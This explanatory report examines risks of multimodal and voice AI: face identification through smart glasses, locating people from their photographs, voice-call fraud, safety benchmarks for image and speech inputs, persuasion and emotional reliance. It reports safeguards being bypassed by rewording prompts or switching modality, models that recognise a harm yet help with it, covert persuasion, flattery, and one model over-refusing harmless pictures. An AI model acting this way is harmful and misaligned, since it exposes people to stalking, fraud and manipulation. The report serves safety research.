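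I-XRAY combined the glasses with a face search engine, a language model and public databases. The face search engine identified people. The language model quickly compiled the results, according to ID Tech's *Harvard Students Connect Meta Ray-Bans to PimEyes Face Search, Provoking Privacy Concerns*. Without face search, the glasses and language model could not have named an unknown passer-by, so the abilities complement each other. But a variety of cameras would have worked in place of the glasses, according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*.

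Joining the parts mainly saved time and attention, because I-XRAY worked automatically, within seconds and without anyone visibly raising a phone. How much the speed matters depends on the harm. A stalker who has a photograph can search for the face that evening and lose nothing by waiting, but a con artist who wants to pose as an old acquaintance needs the name while the stranger is still there. The students showed that such a pose was possible by striking up conversations with strangers as though they had met before.

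Ardayfio said the students had identified dozens of people without their knowledge. The demonstration produced no error rate, but PC Gamer's *Harvard students make utterly dystopic smart glasses that can instantly dox anyone* notes that in the students' own video, I-XRAY mistakes one student for their twin and gives another the wrong name. Such errors create a different danger, since an angry or obsessive user may turn up at the wrong person's home.

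#### Face recognition in commercial glasses

Ray-Ban Meta glasses do not officially offer face recognition, but Meta has come close to adding it. In February, MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the feature could arrive that year and would give wearers information about people through Meta's AI assistant. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, asked federal and state regulators to block it.

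In June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reported that the code was in the glasses' companion app but not switched on. The app was on more than 50 million phones. Meta removed the code a day after the report and called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). A SmarterArticles blog post from 22 September, *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), said the code was still gone and that the system would have compared faces with profiles stored on the phone.

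That design differs from I-XRAY, which searched for faces online. A feature limited to the wearer's own contacts would identify few strangers. The risk depends on whose profiles the phone holds, and a company can change that without altering the glasses or the model.

For now, the main restriction is that no ready-made feature exists, so a would-be user needs some programming skill. A second restriction is a light on the front of the glasses that shows when they are recording. Meta limits the camera if something covers the light, but Horne (2026) reports in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* that some people physically disable it. The light therefore mainly deters casual misuse.

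### Where was this photograph taken?

A multimodal model can also estimate where someone took a photograph, using clues such as architecture, plants, street signs and light. In this case the integration happens inside the model, which has to detect a detail and match it to the places it fits. A separate image recogniser that reported only "house, tree, car" would give a text model too little information to do this.

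How accurately a model can locate a photograph depends on the kind of photograph. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on street scenes from around the world, and many had a median error of under 300 kilometres. That is impressive for a model without special training but useless for finding a person. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. They also did poorly on generic street scenes, but accuracy reached 61 percent on images resembling social media posts.

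*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 13 models and 268 people with little experience of the task could work out where photographs were taken. The researchers took 500 photographs in California that imitated what people post online, including selfies and pictures of private homes. They used California law's threshold for a "precise" location, which is one that places someone within 1,850 feet (about 564 metres).

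| Who guessed | Share of photographs answered | Share placed within 564 m | Median error when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced people | 99% | 6.0% | 37 km |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 17.4% | 4.4 km |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 19.7% | 4.6 km |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 6.0% | 0.4 km |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 5.3% | 30 km |

The best models were about three times as likely as the people to place a photograph within 564 metres of where it was taken. This is the clearest gain in ability among the harms discussed here, and it supports the capability view. The gain is for beginners, since people who practise locating photographs would presumably do much better than the 6 percent. Getting within 564 metres also doesn't identify an address, though a stalker may already know the right neighbourhood or have more than one photograph.

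The figures for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 are low partly because the models left some photographs unanswered. When the request was reworded, GPT-4o answered 74 percent of the photographs it had previously left unanswered and placed 11.6 percent of them within 564 metres of their true location. Claude Opus 4 answered 94 percent of the ones it had left unanswered but placed only 3.9 percent that closely. The original figures therefore understate GPT-4o's ability much more than Claude Opus 4's.

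Luo and colleagues also divided the task between two models, one to pick out clues and one to interpret them. On photographs that the models had answered from the start, this raised the share placed within 564 metres by about 6 percentage points compared with a single model reasoning step by step. On the rest it made almost no difference. The task requires combining visual clues with knowledge, but the best results came from splitting the work between two models.

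### Joining the tools by hand

Combined products add little risk if criminals and stalkers can already connect the separate tools, and for organised fraud this is mostly true. Fang and colleagues mention a British engineering company that lost $25 million after an employee joined a video call with a deepfaked finance chief. That was before GPT-4o existed. In December 2025, Indian police and the FBI broke up a call centre network near Delhi linked to more than 600 American victims and $48.7 million in losses, or roughly $80,000 per victim. A group with that income can afford to pay someone to write a thousand lines of code to connect the tools.

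Automation also saves less in wages than one might expect. At ViKing's prices, an hour of talking cost about $12.70. Excluding the bank transfers, the Illinois calls work out at between $3.50 and $9 an hour. A human caller in a poor country might cost no more. Criminals probably benefit more from software's ability to make thousands of calls at once without recruiting or supervision. Software also can't be arrested, whereas joint operations with Indian authorities led to about 175 arrests in 2025. These advantages would increase the number of attempts, but a pipeline provides them as well as a single voice model does.

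The reply is weaker for stalking and harassment. A jealous former partner is unlikely to build anything like I-XRAY, but can easily show a photograph to an assistant already on their phone. A ready-made product matters most to people who act alone and have no skill, because it removes the need for it. It will probably lead to more attempts rather than more success per attempt, as the deployment view predicts.

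Product restrictions make fraud and surveillance somewhat harder again, but in the early studies they made very little difference. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle login details, and ViKing's language model refused to help with the first version of the task. Both teams got past these refusals by changing their instructions. Restrictions that remove an ability, such as preset voices or the lack of face search in Meta's glasses, seem harder to bypass because changing the prompt can't give a product access to a database it doesn't have.

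Complaints to the FBI about harassment and stalking rose from 11,672 in 2024 to 21,557 in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 763 (3.5 percent) mentioned AI, a share somewhat above the average for all complaints. The FBI does not break these down further, so the AI could have been used to search for faces, work out where photographs were taken, make fake images or generate threatening chatbot messages. Victims who never learn how a stalker found their address would also have no reason to mention AI.

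## Do safeguards trained on text hold for images and speech?

Under the safeguard view, a model that refuses a harmful written request may comply when the same request is spoken or comes with a photograph. Multimodal models usually inherit most of their refusals from the text model inside them. One reason, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), is that harmful images and videos are much harder to collect for training than harmful text. Whether these refusals carry over depends on whether training taught the model to recognise harmful meaning or only to react to particular kinds of text.

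### Evidence from inside the models

A model turns every input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for a pattern in them that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it grants. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, did this for five open models that accept speech. In all five, refusal of a spoken request depended far more on the text model the system was built on than on the signals the study tested where sound enters that model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a pattern derived only from written requests had 99 percent as much influence on spoken requests as one derived from speech. The speech pattern had 73 percent as much influence on written requests as the text pattern, so the overlap is large but incomplete.

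This is good evidence that safeguards trained on text can also work on speech, but all the main recordings were computer-generated readings of written prompts. The model may be producing something like an internal transcript and refusing that, in which case the protection would not extend to meaning carried by tone or background sound.

The results for images are more mixed. D'Incà and colleagues took refusal patterns derived from text and strengthened them while models processed pictures. The models then refused harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, so text and images share at least part of the refusal mechanism. But pictures also pushed the models towards refusal whatever they showed. In the worst case, a version of Google's Gemma 3 refused 96.4 percent of harmless pictures. Subtracting the average effect of plain, randomly coloured images separated harmful pictures from harmless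 ones much better.

In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what triggers a refusal in ten open models that accept images. When the text was openly harmful, five of the models refused more than 90 percent of requests regardless of the picture. When the text was neutral and only the picture was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent. Rates were higher, at 61 to 100 percent, when the picture contained harmful writing, probably because the models read the writing and their safety training on text took effect.

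Refusals of text requests depended heavily on a small set of neurons, about 88 per model on average. The same search found between none and nine for images. Li and colleagues caution that this means visual safety is spread out rather than absent. They found the same imbalance in the four natively multimodal models, so training on text and images together from the start had not removed it. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related effect in two models. Given the same unsafe image and underlying intent, the models were much more inclined to refuse when the wording was openly harmful.

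These results fit together if the same mechanism produces refusals for both words and pictures, but pictures trigger it less reliably. A similar problem can occur when a model generates images. In an experiment in *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers used only text to train a model to refuse to draw feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. The model refused 89 percent of such requests, but it could still draw feet as well as before, and the researchers could still get it to do so.

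### GPT-4o's refusals in text and speech

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice in 2024, OpenAI tested whether the model's refusals carry over to speech. It converted its written safety prompts into speech and compared the model's answers. The model avoided unsafe answers 95 percent of the time in text and 93 percent in audio. It was also about equally likely to avoid refusing harmless requests, at 81 percent in text and 82 percent in audio.

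A rise from 5 to 7 percent means 40 percent more unsafe answers, and expected harm would rise by the same proportion if nothing else changed. But OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so the difference may be due to chance. Audio did slightly better in a second set of results, in the system card's appendix, where 100 percent of audio answers and 99 percent of text answers were not unsafe. Both sets suggest that reading a harmful request aloud made little difference.

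The method could not detect some problems that speech might cause. It used a computer-generated voice to read prompts clearly, which does not represent users who shout, mumble or talk over someone else. OpenAI's testers saw signs that the safeguards weakened with poor sound, background noise, echoes and interruptions, but the company describes this evidence as anecdotal. The evaluation also scored only a transcript of each answer, so it would have passed a reply with innocent words and a menacing delivery.

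Besides relying on the model's refusals, OpenAI ran its existing text filter over transcripts of what the user and the model said. This restored some of the inspection that a pipeline of separate models allows.

#### A failure that a transcript cannot show

In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated a user's voice. ChatGPT's old pipeline could not have done this because the component that produced its speech had no recording of the user to copy.

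Training on text could not have prevented this failure, because the words spoken in the wrong voice may be harmless. OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices and added a separate classifier that checked the audio as the model produced it. If the voice did not match the preset one, the system ended the conversation. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. About 4 percent of its alarms were false in English, and about 5 percent in other languages.

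OpenAI also trained GPT-4o against other risks specific to sound. The released version correctly refused to identify a person by voice in 98 percent of cases, up from 83 percent in an early version. It correctly handled 84 percent of questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, up from 60 percent. These gains suggest that a developer can close such gaps once it has found them.

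#### Newer tests of speech

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *VoxSafeBench* with newer models, in English and Chinese, using text, clear speech, and speech with varied voices and background sounds. They again found that refusals of openly harmful requests carried over from text to speech. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5 percent of these requests in English text and 92.1 percent in clear speech. Under deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, refusals fell sharply in both text and speech, with the larger drop in text.

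Another safeguard, against disclosing secrets, did not carry over from text to speech. The researchers asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers, where the safe response was to leave the secret out. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed it in 23.9 percent of written cases, 77.7 percent of cases with clear speech and 81.2 percent with varied speech. The open models showed no such jump because they already disclosed 67 to 82 percent of the secrets in writing. Reading people's own account numbers back to them may not be a serious harm, but the result shows that one safeguard can fail in speech while another in the same model holds.

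The largest failures occurred when the words were harmless and only the sound made an ordinary answer unsafe. In one task, a child's voice asked about something suitable only for adults, such as using a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro identified the speaker as a child in 83.1 percent of cases when asked directly, but took this into account in only 39.5 percent of its answers. That figure rose to 85 percent when the text stated that the speaker was a child. The model could usually recognize a child's voice and adjust its answer for a child, but it often did not adjust when the voice was the only cue, much like the voice systems that detected a caller's distress but did not act on it.

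Most of these voices were also synthetic. Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with human recordings, but not the one with the child's voice, and the safety and privacy results changed by no more than 3.2 points. Synthetic speech therefore seems a reasonable substitute for human recordings in at least some tests of this kind.

### The same request in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested many more combinations. It put each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, for a total of 23,328 test cases. Some forms used one modality, some paired text with pictures, video or sound, and some combined text and sound with either pictures or video.

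To avoid counting misunderstandings as safe answers, the researchers asked a separate, harmless question about each input and counted only the inputs the model had understood:

harmful answer rate = harmful answers to understood inputs ÷ all understood inputs

| Model | One modality | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
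| Qwen3-Omni | 11.2% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 17.6% | 47.3% | 60.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |
| Unified-IO2 | 60.3% | 57.8% | 64.9% |

For most of the 11 models, the rate of harmful answers rose with each added modality. It rose about fourfold for Gemini 3 Pro but by little more than half for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two open models did not follow this pattern. VITA-1.5 did much worse with two modalities than with one, but no worse with three than with two. Unified-IO2 did slightly better with two modalities than with one, but it had little protection in any form, answering harmfully more than half the time in every condition.

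When a request used three modalities, Gemini 3 Pro refused 64 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 67 percent. Because these rates are so close, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower rate of harmful answers came mostly from what it wrote when it did not refuse. It may have given general or cautionary replies where Gemini 3 Pro gave usable help. Counting only refusals would miss most of the difference in harmful answers.

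The added pictures and sounds mostly repeated the harmful request, rather than supplying separate parts of a danger that the model had to piece together. The benchmark therefore measures how well safeguards work when the form of a request changes, and shows much less about whether a model understands what several inputs mean in combination. The results are more worrying in one respect, because the models did worse even though they received the same harmful content several times.

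The figures are imperfect estimates of p, the share of harmful attempts that get past the safeguards. Each form's rate covers only the requests the model understood in that form, so the sets of requests differ somewhat. Five language models judged the answers by majority vote, and their verdicts on harmfulness matched those of human reviewers in about 90 percent of a sample of 500. Errors of that size could explain the difference between 7 and 9 percent but are unlikely to explain the difference between 7 and 28. The tests also measured only the models themselves, and a consumer product may have filters that block some of the harmful answers.

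However, an average understates the danger from a persistent user, who can try several forms and needs only one to work. For seven of the 11 models, the worst form combined three modalities. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it combined two and had a harmful answer rate of 16.8 percent. Adding a modality to a product can therefore raise the risk even if the safeguards for the existing modalities remain as strong as before.

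### When the danger lies in the combination

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize danger that depends on what an image, a sound and a sentence mean together. Its 1,196 scenarios come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. The model has to label each scenario safe or unsafe, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

The best two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni, each classified about 64 percent of the scenarios correctly. They did best on physical harm and property damage, which often have visible or audible signs. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 81 percent of the unsafe scenarios involving physical harm but only 44 percent of those involving social harm, such as exclusion or exploitation.

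Several models improved when a written description replaced the image, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in noticing the important details in the image. However, the descriptions came from the process that created the scenarios, so they may have pointed out those details.

An analysis of the models' reasoning also suggests that they miss many of the conditions that make a scenario safe or unsafe. Even in its best category, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned fewer than half of them. Models tended to report an office and a slamming door, for example, but not that a job interview had ended abruptly.

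When three models were given the decisive conditions in writing, they correctly classified at least 98 percent of the unsafe scenarios but labelled many more of the safe ones unsafe than before. In one safe scenario, the models inferred from a phone notification alone that a driver was using the phone. A product built on such a model could become safer in dangerous situations only by giving many false warnings.

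MCBench tests judgement rather than refusal, mostly with small or older models, and its images and sounds are computer-generated. A low score shows that a model can miss a danger for reasons unrelated to its willingness to refuse, a problem that more refusal training would not correct. It is not evidence that the model would help someone do harm.

*Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, would help with harmful requests. The study paired 2,902 such requests with short first-person videos of the kind that smart glasses record. Gemini gave unsafe answers to 46.2 percent of the spoken requests. The rate was 50.1 percent when the person wearing the camera would be harmed and 42.2 percent when someone else in view would be. Most of the open models tested had higher rates, up to 87 percent.

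These rates have no plain-text comparison for the same requests, so we cannot tell how much the video and speech contributed. But Han and colleagues also asked the models to describe the intended action, who might be hurt and how, and found that models often recognised a harm and assisted anyway, so better perception alone would not have been enough in those cases. Together with MCBench, the study suggests that a combined system can fail either by missing the danger or by noticing it and not acting on it.

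### Voice safety in GPT-Live

OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation of GPT-Live shows what a developer can achieve after two years of experience with a voice product. OpenAI trained the new voice models with the same safety methods as its main text models and wrote new tests for the ways people use voice. One set of test prompts came from recordings that users had agreed to share. OpenAI generated the other set from its safety policies and converted it to speech. The table compares the safety scores of GPT-Live-1 and its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. The best possible score is 1.

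| Subject | Real prompts: previous | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: previous | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

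GPT-Live-1 improved in every category on the synthetic prompts. Scores on real prompts were closer, and its score for emotional reliance, which concerns users' wellbeing more than misuse, fell slightly. OpenAI found the drop was not statistically significant.

OpenAI warns that it selected the prompts adversarially and that the scores do not reflect how often the models fail in ordinary use. The selection also favours the new model, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10 percent of prompts. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0 and the second about 90 percent, although neither is safer. OpenAI's tests are much less extreme, but the selection of prompts may explain some of the improvement.

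Only a large bias could explain a rise from 0.63 to 0.97, so the progress on illicit requests is probably mostly real. The flat mental health score on real prompts is more disappointing than it looks, because the selection should have helped the new model there too. OpenAI considers the real prompts harder in some ways because they include longer conversations, ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to push the model towards unsafe answers.

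GPT-Live-1 also had access to the larger text model during these tests, as it does in the product people use. The scores therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from safer voice models. The system card does not compare results for the same prompts in speech and text, so it is evidence that voice safety has improved but not that it now equals text safety.

### An inherent weakness or a lag?

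The best evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who gave one open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, different kinds of extra safety training. The table shows how often the model then gave harmful answers to requests it understood.

| Extra safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text examples | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
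| Image and text examples | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

Text examples helped with every form of request, as expected if the model has a shared refusal mechanism, but they helped least when the request included a picture. Examples with images did much better and also cut harmful answers to spoken requests by about two-thirds, despite containing no speech. Developers may therefore not need separate training data for every combination of forms. The extra training lowered the model's score on a general test of multimodal ability by only about one point.

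Some of the weakness remained even when the researchers converted the training examples into the same forms as the test requests, including the three-modality form. The converted examples worked only slightly better than the originals and helped least with three-modality requests. Pan and colleagues conclude that those requests are inherently the hardest. That may be too strong a conclusion to draw from one small model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to only 11.3 percent of three-modality requests.

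Comparing generations of models also suggests that safeguards for images lag behind those for text and don't catch up automatically. In the tests by Li and colleagues where only the picture was harmful, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 62 percent of requests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 89 percent and Qwen3.5-9B refused 93 percent. But a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons at length before it answers refused only 51 percent. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on combined inputs. Developers can evidently lose this protection from one model to the next, even when refusals in text stay strong.

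When a harmful request only changes form, safeguards are therefore weaker mostly because they have not yet caught up with those for text. The gap was already small for plain speech in 2024, so speech provides only weak evidence that safeguards trained on text fail in other modalities. The evidence is much stronger for images and combinations of modalities, where several recent models still gave harmful answers far more often than they did with a single modality.

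Copying text refusals into new formats will not be enough when the danger lies in a tone of voice or in the relation between a sound and a scene, because the words alone often make a request that a model should normally answer. The model has to notice the decisive detail, understand why it matters and change its answer accordingly. Current models fail at each of these steps, though nothing in the evidence shows that the failures are impossible to fix.

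## Does a voice make an AI more persuasive or harder to leave?

Safeguards act mostly on harmful requests, but an AI can change someone's politics or become their main source of company without a harmful request. A voice could make the same words more moving or more convincing, as the capability view would predict. Or it could lead people to have longer, more frequent or more personal conversations without changing the effect of each one, which would support the deployment view.

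### GPT-4o's persuasion trials

In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4o's voice a lower persuasion rating than its text, but the two trials behind the ratings differed in much more than the medium, so the lower rating may not mean that speech made the model less persuasive.

| | Text trial | Voice trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI material | Articles and chatbot conversations | Audio clips and spoken conversations |
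| Human comparison | Articles by professional writers | Clips and conversations by people |
| Outcome | Opinions on selected political topics | Hypothetical party preferences |
| Result | No more persuasive than people overall, but more persuasive in 3 of 12 comparisons | 78% of the human effect for clips, 65% for conversations |
| Follow-up | None reported | One week later |

The human comparison may matter most. OpenAI compared the text chatbot with fixed articles but the spoken chatbot with people, a harder standard because people, like the chatbots, could answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study of British adults, gives an idea of how much harder. A written conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41 percent more than a fixed AI-written message did, and one with GPT-4.5 shifted them 52 percent more.

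More than 3,800 people took part in the voice trial, all in US states where the Senate race was not expected to be close. The 78 percent figure compares GPT-4o with a human clip and the 65 percent figure compares it with a human conversation, so the lower figure does not mean that GPT-4o was worse at conversation than at monologue. For example, if a human clip moved opinion by 2 points and a human conversation moved it by 4, the AI clip would have moved it by about 1.6 points and the AI conversation by 2.6.

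A week later, the AI's persuasive effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI reports 0.8 percent for AI conversations and −0.72 percent for AI clips. It does not give the human figures for that week, so human persuasion may have faded just as fast. In the British study, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a written conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. But that study measured opinions on political issues rather than party preferences, so comparing the two does not show that spoken persuasion fades faster than written persuasion.

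OpenAI's testers had worried that false claims would be more convincing in an emotional or emphatic voice. The trial, as OpenAI describes it, did not compare emotional delivery with plain delivery, so it did not test this. It is good evidence that GPT-4o's voice was not more persuasive than people in 2024, but it does not show whether GPT-4o was more persuasive by voice than in writing.

AI has become more persuasive in writing since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now beats even expert persuaders. Researchers who study spoken persuasion, however, say there are still few comparisons of voice with text.

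### The same AI in writing and in speech

A cleaner test would give everyone the same AI and randomise only whether they read it, hear it or see it. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) came fairly close. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainable shopping with one of four speaking avatars or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. All the AI systems had the same facts about packaging. One avatar was an ordinary, unnamed woman with instructions parallel to the text chatbot's, so comparing these two shows the combined effect of a voice and a face.

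Participants then chose between products with more and less packaging in four categories. Those who had talked to the avatar of the unnamed woman picked 0.4 more sustainable products on average than those who had typed to the text chatbot (plausible range 0.1 to 0.7). The text chatbot had no more effect on these choices than having no conversation. The difference between the avatar's and the text chatbot's effects on environmental attitudes could easily have been due to chance. None of the AI systems increased the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause.

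The shopping result favours the capability view, because people who had the same facts chose differently when they heard them from a speaking avatar. But nobody bought anything, and the study cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the face. The effect may also be short-lived. About half the participants came back two months later, and only those who had talked to an avatar of a beluga whale still chose significantly more sustainable products than the group with no conversation. Some of them had also talked to their avatar again in the meantime.

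*Future You* (2025) did separate voice from face. Participants talked with an AI version of their future self, which was meant to make them feel more connected to the person they would become. Their average score for this feeling rose by 1.12 points with text, 0.96 with voice and 1.36 with an avatar. The researchers describe the three improvements as comparable. If a voice alone made an AI much more influential, the voice version would probably not have had the smallest gain.

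*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could change people's minds in both text and audio conversations. The audio group had only 24 people, who also saw a transcript, so the study can't show whether text or audio is more persuasive.

#### Arguments, flattery and tone

The content of a spoken argument may matter more than the voice that delivers it. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. A separate model read GPT-4o's replies aloud, though people could interrupt. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views.

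The study measured opinions on an 11-point scale. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When it argued the opposite, it moved them by only 0.38 points. It also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" when it wasn't instructed to take a side.

The two opposing versions used the same speech model, so the voice is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The more persuasive version introduced new evidence in 98 percent of conversations, compared with 88 percent for the other. It engaged with the person's own reasons in 85 percent of conversations, compared with 52 percent. Both versions flattered people in nearly every conversation. People who were flattered found the AI more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

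These are associations, and good arguments for one side may have been easier to find. Frantzi and colleagues also had no text group for comparison. But their result fits earlier evidence, summarised in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), that AI changes attitudes largely by making many factual claims. If so, speech may even be less persuasive than text, because most people read faster than they can listen.

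The same 2026 paper compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation style and found no correlation between how much each changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour, such as signing a petition. A voice could therefore affect what people do more than what they believe. That would fit the shopping experiment, but not the finding that a voice did not increase pledges to charity. It would also matter for fraud, because a scammer needs the victim to act but does not need to change their mind for long.

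#### Persuasion in daily use

Frantzi and colleagues suggest that small shifts in opinion could accumulate with daily use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) is evidence against this. In one open conversation, an AI assistant moved opinions on universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The researchers then tried covert persuasion for eight weeks and consistently tried to expose participants to as much of it as possible. They estimate that this would have changed votes by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7, which includes no effect.

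Experiments that measure opinion immediately after one conversation probably exaggerate how much AI influences people in ordinary life, whether it speaks or writes. An AI that someone relies on for company might have more influence than a chatbot that brings up basic income now and then. Researchers have directly tested whether a voice makes such reliance more likely.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

During early testing of GPT-4o, some users talked to the model as though they had a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." OpenAI called these cases apparently benign but said they needed further study. It then ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

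The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. For 28 days, participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and they could use it more if they wished. Chance decided which of three forms they received:

- ordinary text
- a neutral voice, with instructions to be professional and emotionally distant
- an engaging voice, with instructions to be livelier than ChatGPT's usual voice

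Participants were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. One group received personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, another received practical ones, such as how to save money, and the third could talk about anything. The three forms and three conversation types made nine groups of about 109 people each. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use, meaning use that seems compulsive or unhealthy.

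*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first analysis, from March 2025, which seemed to favour voice. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those with text. The advantage weakened with heavier use. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than those with text.

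The researchers have since revised these conclusions. In the current abstract, they report no significant effect of either the form or the kind of conversation on any of the four outcomes. Participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The first analysis may have made voice look better because it adjusted for time spent. Suppose a voice keeps everyone talking longer and has no other effect. An ordinary person in the voice group might then talk for ten minutes a day, while in the text group only people already prone to dependence use ChatGPT for that long. Comparing the ten-minute users in each group would then set ordinary people against vulnerable ones, and voice would wrongly seem protective. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

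#### How much the null result rules out

With about 327 people per form, the trial could reliably detect an average difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A large effect on the typical user over four weeks is therefore unlikely. The trial is much weaker evidence about rare, severe harm. If a voice made one person in a hundred seriously dependent, each voice group would contain about three such people, too few to change the average noticeably.

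Some features of the trial could also have hidden an effect. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. People in the voice groups could still type, which made the groups more alike. More than 60 percent of recruits did not complete the study, and they may have reacted differently from those who did. Nearly 70 percent of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice, and four weeks may be too short for attachment to develop.

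The trial also used a 2024 voice mode, in which the user and the AI took turns speaking. Newer full-duplex voices can listen and speak at the same time, which is closer to human conversation. OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live found no clear improvement in how it handles emotional reliance in real conversations. A trial of the same size with a full-duplex voice might give a different result.

### When people choose to talk

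Ordinary use of ChatGPT gives a very different impression. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional signs, such as affection or requests for support, in 398,707 text and voice conversations from late 2024. Most signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

This gap could arise without any effect of voice, because people choose when to speak and when to type. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 users are lonely. Thirty of the lonely users and 45 of the others choose voice. Then 40 percent of voice users are lonely, compared with about 8 percent of text users, even though voice has made nobody lonelier. The same person may also type a question about a spreadsheet at work and talk about a bad day in the evening.

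In the trial, where people could not choose between text and voice, ChatGPT's own messages contained emotional signs more often in text than with either voice, even the engaging one. The comparison is imperfect because the voices had special instructions. But if voice itself had produced most of the gap in ordinary use, some of that gap should have appeared in the trial too. Self-selection is a better explanation, which favours the deployment view.

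In late 2024, ChatGPT still offered its older pipeline voice alongside GPT-4o's native one. Conversations with the pipeline voice contained slightly more emotional signs, even though its speech was slower and less expressive. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the newer voice, but this result, too, is hard to reconcile with the idea that a more natural voice made conversations intimate.

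Emotional use was also highly concentrated among a few users. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of the native voice for up to three months. For most kinds of emotional sign, most of these users showed it rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half their conversations. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the signs mostly stayed level or declined, but they increased for a minority. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT caused the increases because they did not know what else was happening in these people's lives.

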